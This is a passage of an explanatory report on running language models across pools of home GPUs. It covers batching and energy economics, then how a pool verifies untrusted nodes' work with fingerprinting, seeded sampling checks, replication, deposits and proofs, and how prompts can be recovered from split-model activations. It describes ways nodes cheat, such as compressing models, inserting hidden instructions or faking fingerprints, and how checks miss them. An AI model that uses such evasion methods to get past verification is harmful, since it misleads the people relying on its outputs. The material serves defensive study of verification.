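Different systems still have no common way to share a pipeline. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a framework to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Their draft would give each stage a deadline and reroute work when a node falls behind, but it leaves the message formats and protocols to later documents.

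## Why does the same chip do more work in a data centre?

Slow links between machines explain only part of a pool's disadvantage. A data centre also gets far more tokens from each chip than most owners get at home, mainly because it has many requests to process at once.

### One user on one graphics card

Reading the active weights for every token sets an upper limit on a GPU's speed for a single user:

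tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports tests of open models on gaming cards, including the RTX 5090, whose memory moves about 1,800 gigabytes per second. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, has 8.2 billion weights, which take up 8.2 gigabytes at one byte each. Reading all of them once per token limits the card to 1,800 ÷ 8.2, or about 220 tokens per second.

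The arithmetic takes hardly any of that time. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so 220 tokens a second take about 3.6 trillion operations a second. The card can do 838 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

Actual speeds are lower than the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports 140 tokens per second from Qwen3-8B on an H100 handling one request at a time, against a limit of 204 at two bytes per weight. Large servers fall much further short. According to *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could in theory generate 3,047 tokens per second for one user of the open model GLM-5. The best result with conventional software was 256, because the GPUs lose time starting and coordinating thousands of small calculations.

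### Sharing each reading of the weights

Extra requests in a batch cost almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. At one byte per weight, that happens at a batch size of

peak operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

This is about 233 requests for an RTX 5090 and 295 for an H100. Verma measured the effect of batching on one H100, assuming a rental price of $4 an hour:

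| Requests at once | Output tokens per second | Rental cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | $7.96 |
| 8 | 947 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 3,377 | $0.33 |
| 128 | 10,230 | $0.11 |
| Continuous batching | 17,686 | $0.06 |

In continuous batching, the software adds a new request as soon as another finishes. The same chip running the same model produced 127 times as many tokens, while the recorded delay rose only from 1.8 to 6.5 seconds.

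The KV cache often limits the batch before arithmetic does, because every request needs its own. In a standard model, each token of text takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the heads are the parts of each layer that look back at earlier text. With the larger Qwen3-14B loaded, Verma's H100 had room to cache about 245,000 tokens. That is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each, but only nine copies of the tenant's 25,000-token lease. Long prompts also take time to read. Knoop and Holtmann's RTX 5090 wrote 6,894 tokens per second with 128 short requests, 411 with eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens, and 94 with four of about 32,000.

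Large batches require a steady supply of requests. The average number in progress is the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. Suppose a household asks 100 questions a day and each answer takes 50 seconds. Its card is busy for about 6% of the day, nearly always with a batch of one. If a thousand such households sent their questions to one node, it would have about 58 in progress on average. A pool can therefore gain much of a data centre's advantage by sending requests to a few busy nodes instead of running each member's requests on that member's own machine.

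Software accounts for some of the gap. Verma got 24 tokens per second from a basic program with one request at a time, compared with 140 from vLLM, which a pool can install for free.

### What fast links add

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches, because different requests use different experts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so a batch of 56 gives each expert only one token on average. If requests choose experts evenly, a batch of 64 uses about 68% of them. The hardware must then read about a terabyte of weights, compared with 58 gigabytes for one request. It reads 18 times as much to write 64 times as many tokens, so the reading per token falls only by a factor of three and a half. For each expert to work on 100 tokens at once, the batch needs 5,600 requests.

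Expert parallelism makes such batches practical. It keeps every GPU busy, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, and it leaves more memory for caches because each GPU holds only some of the experts. But it works well only over very fast links. In DeepSeek R1 tests reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, racks that connect 72 GPUs could spread the experts over 32 GPUs, while eight-GPU servers were limited to eight.

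Data centres can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, and if both run on the same chip, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating them means moving the KV cache to the decode chips after prefill. Verma found that separating the phases on a single server made it slower because there was no fast link for this transfer. The transfer would take far longer between homes. With Llama 3 70B, the lease's cache would be 7.6 gigabytes, which would take about 17 minutes to send at 60 megabits per second.

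A server can save even more work by keeping the caches of earlier prompts. An AI agent working on a program sends mostly the same text at every step. SemiAnalysis recorded real coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens and calculated that a server could reuse up to 99.2% of a typical input. A pool can reuse caches too, but only while the node that holds the cache stays online.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

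In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the service running its V3 and R1 models had used an average of 226.75 servers over 24 hours, and 278 at the peak (DeepSeek AI Insights, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, 2025). Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

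Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service received 608 billion input tokens in one day, 56.3% of which were already in its cache. It generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 per second for each user. Prefill ran on groups of four servers and decode on groups of 18 (144 GPUs). Each decode server generated about 14,800 tokens per second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

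At those speeds, each decode server must have been handling about 700 requests at once, and each group of 18 servers about 12,700. Averaged over the day and all 1,814 GPUs, including those doing prefill, the service generated 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $87,072 a day, or about 52 cents per million output tokens.

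Other teams have since matched this performance with free software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 12 servers with eight H100s each. A university, or anyone else with enough closely connected chips and enough requests to fill them, could do the same.

### Speed for each user against tokens per chip

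A provider can run smaller batches to give each user faster answers, but each chip then produces much less. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

The next table compares newer chips in eight-GPU servers with older ones in 72-GPU racks, using figures from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*. The model has 1.6 trillion weights. The figures look far higher than DeepSeek's because they count input as well as output, and most of the input comes from the cache.

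| Tokens per second for each user | B300 servers (tokens per second per GPU) | GB200 racks (tokens per second per GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71,955 | No result |
| 100 | 8,337 | 65,387 |
| 150 | 7,588 | 18,646 |
| 200 | 4,418 | 3,017 |

At 100 tokens per second per user, the older chips handled almost eight times as much work because of their faster links. SemiAnalysis compared closely related chips and found a smaller but still large effect. At 155 tokens per second per user, the GB300 rack processed 20,218 tokens per second per chip and the B300 server processed 6,876. At 220 tokens per second per user, the rack processed only about one and a half times as much per chip as the server.

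Memory matters as much as links. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic rating, but the H200 has more memory and moves data faster. At 50 tokens per second per user, an H200 processed 982 tokens per second of DeepSeek R1 and an H100 processed 74, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. At one byte each, R1's 671 billion weights fit on eight H200s but not on eight H100s. When users waited longer and each chip ran at its best speed, the H200 processed only about twice as many tokens as the H100. A pool of older chips therefore comes much closer to matching a data centre on overnight work than on live chat.

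### Energy and cost per token

Large batches also use less energy per token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that they spread a GPU's fixed energy use over more tokens, although they use more energy in total.

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer graphics card, apparently one prompt at a time. The smallest used 0.27 joules per token, and a 7-billion-weight model used up to 8.6 times as much. The table below compares these results with other setups, using Knoop and Holtmann's electricity price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and Chen and colleagues' rental price of 56 cents an hour for an RTX 5090.

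| Setup | Model | GPU energy per output token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home RTX 4060 Ti, one user | 7 billion weights | 2.4 joules | $0.08 (electricity only) |
| Home RTX 5090, 128 requests | Qwen3-8B | 0.045 joules | $0.0015 (electricity only) |
| Rented RTX 5090, 128 requests | Qwen3-8B | 0.045 joules | $0.02 |
| Rented H100, one request | Qwen3-8B | 4.7 joules | $7.96 |
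| Rented H100, large batch | Qwen3-8B | 0.10 joules | $0.06 to $0.11 |
| GB300 rack, 50 tokens per second per user | DeepSeek V4 | Not given | $0.16 |

The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports the figure in the last row, which comes from SemiAnalysis. Home cards do well with small models. With a full batch, the RTX 5090 used less than half as much energy per token as the H100, partly because it ran the model at 4 bits per weight while the H100 used 16.

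These figures exclude the energy used by the rest of the computer and the building. Knoop and Holtmann put the additional energy for a home machine at 20% to 40%. In a data centre, AI chips account for 50% to 70% of the energy, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), so the total is 1.4 to 2 times what the chips use.

Fast answers also take a lot of energy in the newest data centres. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) examined early results for Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, running DeepSeek R1. At 300 tokens per second per user, the rack generated 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per token.

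### When electricity costs more than buying tokens

The electricity for a million tokens costs

joules per token × price per kilowatt-hour ÷ 3.6

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost 30 cents per million output tokens. With electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a home machine's electricity alone would cost more than that if it used over 9 joules per token. At 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Knoop and Holtmann give for Germany and Italy, the limit is 2.7 joules. An RTX 4060 Ti serving one user would exceed that limit once the rest of the computer is included. Even at the European average of about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card's electricity alone costs 18 cents per million tokens, more than the total cost of serving the far larger DeepSeek V4 on a GB300 rack.

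Home cards are much better suited to long documents. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the RTX 5090's electricity cost 14 cents per million output tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite charges 7.5 cents per million input tokens on top of its output price, so with 512-token answers it costs about $5.10 per million output tokens, or 37 times as much. A pool could process 100,000 leases cheaply if a small model were good enough.

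At the other extreme, K3 split across a chain of 93 homes takes about three seconds per token when serving one user. If each computer drew just 100 watts, generating a million tokens would use about $930 of electricity, while Moonshot charges $15. The pool would have to process more than 60 requests at once, without slowing any of them, before its electricity cost less than Moonshot's price.

### What favours the pool

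People with GPUs at home have already paid for their cards and have power connections. A rack's owner has to recover the cost of the chips, the building and the electricity. Ibarra and colleagues put this total at $2.36 per GPU-hour for a GB300. A home computer with an RTX 5090 uses about 5 cents of electricity an hour at American prices.

This advantage disappears if members have to buy cards for the pool. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that, compared with paying for OpenAI's cheap GPT-5 nano model, a $2,000 RTX 5090 would pay for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but would take 24 years at one million. Using an existing card also has a cost, since its owner could rent it out.

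Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. In a home with plain electric heaters, that heat replaces heating the owner would have paid for, so computing in winter adds almost nothing to the bill. The saving is only a third as large in a home with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity. In summer the heat is useless, and an owner with air conditioning pays to remove it. A pool with members in both hemispheres could move work to wherever it is cold.

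### How efficient pooled chips are

We can measure a pool's relative efficiency as its tokens per H100e divided by a data centre's tokens per H100e for the same model. The available tests used different software and settings, so these ranges are rough estimates:

| Arrangement | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Small model on single nodes, with full batches | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Small model on single nodes, each serving only its owner | 0.01 to 0.05 |
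| Large model split across servers with several data-centre GPUs | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| Large model split across home computers | 0.01 to 0.05 |

On a small model, Qwen3-8B, the RTX 5090 generated 39% as many tokens per second as the H100. Its arithmetic rating is 42% of the H100's, so it generated about 0.9 times as many tokens per unit of rated arithmetic. But the RTX 5090 ran the model at 4 bits, which made it 1.58 times as fast as at 16 bits. Without that advantage, the ratio would be about 0.6. Newer data-centre chips do more inference per H100e than the H100 does, so the ratio against them is about 0.3.

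In SemiAnalysis's comparison, eight-GPU B300 servers processed 34% to 66% as many tokens per chip as GB300 racks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, spreading a pipeline across the United States reduced throughput by 2% to 58%. Multiplying the two effects suggests that a dispersed pool of servers running large models would process roughly 15% to 65% as many tokens per chip as the racks. This estimate applies to overnight work, since such a pool could not match the speeds per user in the rack tests.

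Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-weight model on three RTX 5090s over slow home internet connections and got 67 tokens per second, or 53 per H100e. Verma got 2,236 tokens per second from one H100 with a model of similar size, so the relative efficiency of the home setup was about 0.02. Better software could raise that figure, because communication took only about half the time even when the nodes were in different states.

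These ranges show where cheap home electricity makes up for lower efficiency. A GB300 has roughly the arithmetic rating of six RTX 5090s. For the home cards' electricity to cost less per token than the rack does at $2.36 an hour, their relative efficiency must exceed about 0.12 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.27 at 27 cents and 0.41 at 40 cents. Small models with full batches easily meet this threshold in the United States but may not in Germany. A large model split across homes misses it everywhere unless its heat replaces heating that members would otherwise pay for.

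Data-centre hardware is also becoming more efficient. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin processes up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack, although SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Ibarra and colleagues found that it processes only about twice as many at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. Pools will therefore fall behind fastest on quick answers, which are already the hardest for them to provide.

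## How can a pool tell whether a stranger's machine did the work?

Every estimate of a pool's output so far assumes that members' machines run the model they claim to run. A data centre's owner can inspect its servers, but a pool receives text from computers it can't inspect.

A node can return a bad answer in several ways:

- It can make something up without running the model.
- It can run a smaller or more compressed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists subtler shortcuts, such as skipping layers, using fewer experts or cutting the prompt short.
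- It can copy another node's answer, or reuse an old answer to a similar question.
- It can run the right model but alter the output on purpose, for example with a hidden instruction to recommend a product.
- It can pose as many nodes, known as a Sybil attack, to outvote honest members.
- It can fail by accident, because of faulty memory or wrong settings.

Compressing the model is probably the most tempting way to cheat for a node operator who is paid per token. The owner of an RTX 5090 could earn 58% more by running a model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and few customers would notice the small drop in quality.

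Bad nodes do more damage when a model is split across homes. If 1% of nodes are faulty or dishonest, a chain of 93 nodes has a 61% chance of including at least one.

### What audits of commercial hosts have found

Customers of companies that host open models have the same problem, and several teams have tested those hosts. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service, using an audit that takes 600 one-token requests. All six differed by more than chance could explain, while DeepSeek's service passed. The audit can't distinguish a dishonest host from one that uses different software.

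*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

Hosts often make honest mistakes. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot published with its Kimi K2.6 model, reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. Moonshot traced many of the odd test scores users had reported to wrong settings. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM in which the model's requests to outside tools were badly broken, although Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 such requests without a formatting error. Concentrated owners make mistakes too.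 Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic took weeks to find a bug that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

A pool has to catch mistakes as well as fraud, and it shouldn't assume every failed check is deliberate. Moonshot's test suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. A pool could run it for each new version of its software, but not for every member.

Reading the answers doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of compressed versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues also warn that a dishonest host can recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those. A pool hands out the jobs and has the weights, so it can avoid this problem by checking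 ordinary work.

### Why honest machines give different answers

Machines that run the same job correctly often get different answers, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. This makes it hard to check a stranger's work by running the job again and comparing the answers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01.

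A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests in the batch. The order slightly changes the result, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, and every later token then follows from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice turned off, produced 80 different answers.

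### Giving the same job to two machines

Volunteer computing projects dealt with a simpler form of this problem long before language models. Most use BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley (Anderson 2019, *BOINC*). If a project has no better test, the server can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the results if they agree. Otherwise it sends more copies until enough results agree or it reaches a limit. Projects can allow small numerical differences, or send every copy of a job to computers of the same type, which round numbers the same way.

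Running everything twice halves the pool's capacity. BOINC avoids most of this duplication with adaptive replication. The server counts how many jobs in a row each machine has got right. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. Anderson reports that this brings the total work close to one run per job while keeping the error rate low.

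Replication suits short answers better than long ones. Two honest summaries of a lease may have almost no sentences in common, but a pool can easily compare answers to a yes-or-no question about the rent. However, short answers are also easier to guess. If 95% of leases have no clause allowing a rent increase, a node could answer "no" every time without reading any of them and agree with honest nodes 95% of the time. Anderson proposes requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate steps, much as DESCHALL did in its search for the DES key.

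Sending a job to two machines also gives no protection if the same person controls both. An attacker with a share f of the nodes receives both copies with probability about f², which is 1% for a tenth of the pool and 25% for half of it.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the model's intermediate numbers

Checking a language model's work takes less compute than producing it, because the checker already has the finished text and needs only prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. Jaghouar and colleagues say a check can finish up to 100 times faster than the original job.

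Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use this to verify intermediate results:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the node takes the activations from the model's last layer and picks out the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least.
2. It encodes these values and their positions as a polynomial and sends the result, which takes up 258 bytes. The full activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
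3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values again and compares them with the node's.

The check allows for some disagreement. One of its tests counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. More than 38 mismatches means failure. Honest and altered runs fell well on either side of that limit:

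| What differed between node and checker | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs (A100s and RTX 4090s) | 20 at most |
| Only the software for one step, attention | 28 at most |
| The node added a hidden instruction | 67 at least |
| The node ran another model | 125 at least |

Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed cheats in these tests. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

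The perfect score doesn't cover the most tempting cheat, which is probably to reduce numerical precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4. The precision test compared only 32-bit with 16-bit calculations. Ong and colleagues say the margin for 8 bits is small, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect such reductions.

A node can also write an answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large one and send a genuine fingerprint. The node still has to hold the large model, but it replaces slow decode with faster prefill. TOPLOC can't detect this because it checks the calculations and not sampling, the step that chooses each token. INTELLECT-2's validators added a separate check on sampling.

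### DiFR: checking the choice of each token

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a cheating node can attribute almost any plausible answer to chance. DiFR's main method prevents this by fixing the randomness in advance. The pool gives the node a seed, a number from which software generates a repeatable series of random values. The node adds one of these values to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

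The checker uses the same seed, so it knows which token an honest node should have picked. Its measure of disagreement for each token is

gap = total score of the checker's choice − total score of the node's choice

The gap is zero when the machine and the checker choose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens from honest machines. When rounding differences lead them to choose different tokens, the two are usually nearly tied, so the gap is small. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

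The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with false alarms held below 1%. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing.

| What the node changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the KV cache to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
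| Raised the randomness setting by a tenth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A thousand tokens are therefore enough to catch a node that compresses the weights to 4 bits, and the node has to send only its answer. Smaller changes can be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between honest nodes' GPUs. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the node, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in randomness.

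In some tests, software affected the results more than hardware did. With this model, an honest run in a different program diverged about as much as a run with a compressed KV cache. A pool that lets members choose their own software will either accuse honest members or miss cheats.

Karvonen and colleagues also offer a fingerprint of the activations that needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit weights from two to four tokens. It can't check the choice of tokens either, so they recommend using both methods for critical work.

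### Making inference repeatable

If honest machines always produced exactly the same numbers, a pool wouldn't need thresholds. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that they often can with ordinary software. Separate cards of the same type gave results identical to the last bit when they used the same software, number format, batch size and method of dividing the model. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

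Running a model on one A100 gave the same results as splitting its layers over two or four, which is encouraging for pools that use pipelines. But a node has to record its batch size at every step, and the checker normally needs the same type of GPU as the node. Cankaya removed the second requirement for some chips by writing a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. The program matched every intermediate number in the tested parts of a 4-billion-weight model on four types of Nvidia data-centre GPU.

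Another approach is to use software whose results don't depend on the batch. Estimates of its overhead vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 61.5% for an early version by Thinking Machines and 34% for a later one in the serving program SGLang. Cankaya gives a throughput loss of only about 20% for the Thinking Machines version, and notes that DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for decode with V4. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable results cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

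These modes don't yet guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (2026) tested the ones in vLLM and SGLang and found mismatches in both when the server divided up prompts or reused cached text differently. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different results. A pool of mixed home computers could follow BOINC's example and compare results only between machines with the same GPU and software.

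### How many jobs to check

A pool doesn't have to check everything. Suppose a node cheats on a share c of its jobs, and the pool checks each job with probability q. If every check gives the right verdict, the chance that the node gets through n jobs without detection is

(1 − qc)ⁿ

If a pool checks 5% of jobs and a node cheats on 10% of its jobs, the node has a 0.5% chance of being caught on each job. Its chance of going uncaught for 1,000 jobs is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If a check takes a fifth to a third as much computing as the job, these checks add only 1% to 1.7% to the pool's work.

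Rarer cheating takes much longer to detect. A node that cheats on 1% of its jobs has a 61% chance of surviving the first 1,000, and the pool needs about 9,200 jobs to reduce that to 1%. Imperfect checks have a similar effect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a formula for the number of checks needed:

checks = ln(1/δ) ÷ (share of jobs faked × chance that a check exposes a fake)

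Here δ is the acceptable risk of missing the cheat. If a node fakes a tenth of its jobs, a check exposes a fake half the time, and δ is 1%, the pool needs 92 checks.

The total number of jobs doesn't appear in this formula, so a large pool needs no more checks than a small one to detect a given rate of cheating across all its work. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Without a GPU, rerunning that many samples every day for a model with 100 billion active weights would take at least 30 server processors. A false record in the sample shows only that someone in the pool is cheating, so the pool needs enough samples from each member to judge them individually.

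The node must also commit to its answers before the pool chooses which jobs to check. Otherwise it can do those jobs properly and fake the rest.

### New names, deposits and reputation

The formula assumes that detection ends the cheating. But if anyone can join under a new name for free, an expelled cheat can return. If the pool checks 5% of jobs, a cheat gets an average of 19 fakes accepted under each name before one is caught, however far apart the fakes are. Someone with an endless supply of names could fake every job, and the pool would accept 95% of the fakes.

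A deposit makes each name cost something. Suppose a fake takes no work, earns r if the pool doesn't check it and loses the deposit D if it does. Cheating stops paying when

D > r × (1 − q) ÷ q

If the pool checks 5% of jobs (q = 5%), the deposit must be more than 19 times the payment for a job, and at 1% the deposit must be more than 99 times the payment. The pool must also finish its checks before it pays, or a node could submit a thousand fake results at once and lose only one deposit.

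A false alarm can cost an honest member its deposit. If a check wrongly fails honest nodes 1% of the time, an honest node checked 50 times over 1,000 jobs has a 39% chance of at least one false accusation. A pool should repeat a failed check on more text before it takes anyone's deposit. Ong and colleagues add that a malicious customer might search for prompts that make honest nodes fail the check.

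A pool can use reputation instead of money to deter cheating. BOINC keeps a record for each machine, and its server duplicates all of a new machine's early jobs. If a pool required 100 correct jobs before it switched to checking 5% of them, a cheat would have to do 100 honest jobs to get away with an average of 19 fakes before being caught. Cheating would then be a poor way to save electricity, but duplicating early jobs also means that honest newcomers add little capacity at first.

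### Disputes and mathematical proofs

Some blockchain projects check work only if someone objects. A node publishes its result on a shared ledger and leaves a deposit. Anyone can rerun the job and challenge the result before a deadline. The two sides then compare their records at the halfway point, find which half contains the disagreement and repeat the process on that half. A thousand-token answer from Kimi K3 takes about 200 trillion operations, so 48 rounds would narrow the dispute to one operation, which the ledger can check with little computation. Inference must be exactly repeatable, because rounding differences between machines would otherwise cause disputes between honest operators. The method also needs at least one honest person to rerun the work before the deadline.

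*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no challenger or full rerun. The node commits to all its intermediate numbers with a short code, so it can't change them later. The checker then asks for a few of those numbers along random paths from the output back to the input.

A zero-knowledge proof gives a much stronger guarantee. The node produces a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly, which others can check without rerunning the model or seeing private data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the zkLLM system takes just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues extrapolate from zkLLM's speed that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about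 23 days. Their estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and one proof covering a single pass over the finished text should take far less time. Even so, spending 15 minutes to prove work that takes a GPU seconds would use up most of a pool's capacity.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests combining proofs with spot checks by proving only a small random share of requests. *FlashProve-Next* aims to prove the calculations that servers actually run, in a form that an ordinary processor can check. Much of this research tries to keep the weights secret, which a pool running an open model doesn't need. If a pool can rerun jobs on trusted machines, that will usually be cheaper than using proofs.

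Secure hardware, which issues a signed record of the software running on a chip, slows inference much less than proofs do. Cai and colleagues caution that it requires specific infrastructure, so it would exclude many home computers.

### Attackers who don't care about the money

Spot checks and deposits work well against people who want payment without doing the work, but less well against an attacker who wants to change particular answers. Suppose a landlord's agent joins the pool, handles thousands of leases honestly and alters ten. If the pool checks 5% of jobs, there is a 60% chance that it checks none of those ten. The agent's good reputation makes the attack easier, and losing a deposit may be a minor expense.

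A well-funded attacker can also make changes that are hard to measure. Ong and colleagues expect TOPLOC to have trouble detecting small edits to a prompt or slight retraining of the weights. DiFR needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect some changes, so a single altered sentence could go undetected. Exact comparison is much stronger because the check fails if any change to the node's calculations affects the numbers. Cankaya designed it for agreements between rival nations, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

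A pool should check every job that someone has a reason to sabotage. This would add a fifth to a third to the compute required, if prefill takes as little compute as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. If the pool picks checkers at random from its members and an attacker runs a tenth of them, one check in ten is worthless. Known organisations such as universities could do the checking instead, but they would need machines that can hold the whole model. Few organisations own enough equipment for a model as large as Kimi K3, so members would have to trust those few.

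## Could a pool keep prompts private and keep running against opposition?

Spot checks catch cheats by giving a finished job to a second machine, which also shows the prompt to a second stranger. This hardly matters for public documents, but it may determine whether anyone uses the pool for material like the tenant's lease or a company's unreleased program.

A node that runs a whole model has to read the prompt. If a pool splits the model by layers, most nodes receive only activations. A person can't read these directly, but anyone with the public weights can work backwards from them to the prompt.

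### Recovering a prompt from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for practically any trained weights, different prompts produce different activations, so the activations are enough to identify the prompt. Their program, SipIt, recovers the text one token at a time. It guesses a token, runs the model up to the layer in question and compares the result with the activations it has. If they match, it keeps the token and moves on to the next. Otherwise, it uses the mismatch to choose a better guess, so it typically tries only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

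SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, averaging 28 seconds each. It also recovered every ten-token prompt tested on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each on an A100. At that rate, the 25,000-token lease would take 16 days, so a snooping node could not decode everything that passed through it, but it could store the activations and decode the ones that seemed valuable.

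The attack also works on larger models in conditions close to those of a real pool. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, split Llama-65B among four participants. The user held the first quarter of the layers, and one of the others tried to reconstruct 150 airline reviews. The second participant recovered 92.0% of the tokens, and about 75% of names and other key terms in full. The last participant, which had to undo 60 layers, recovered 88.4% of the tokens and about 66% of the key terms. Accuracy was above 90% on medical and court records.

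An attacker can also tell when a reconstructed prompt is wrong without seeing the original. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's hidden states. Their method was far slower than SipIt, but a wrong token left a large, measurable error.

Ways of disguising the numbers that take little compute have not worked well. When Qu and colleagues added a little random noise to the activations, the attack still recovered 88% of the tokens. With ten times as much noise, it recovered 79.5%, and the model's output was much worse. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports an attack on scrambled KV caches that, after calibration on a 2,048-token text, recovered all the tokens but not their order. A language model then put many of them back in sequence.

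### Keeping the first and last layers at home

A user can run the first few layers on a trusted machine and send the pool only the resulting activations. The last layers also need to run on a trusted machine, because the activations just before them reveal the answer.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tests this arrangement against a simple attacker. The attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when two layers ran on the user's own machine, and about 35% when eight did. The test set had only 221 samples, and results varied by 10% between runs.

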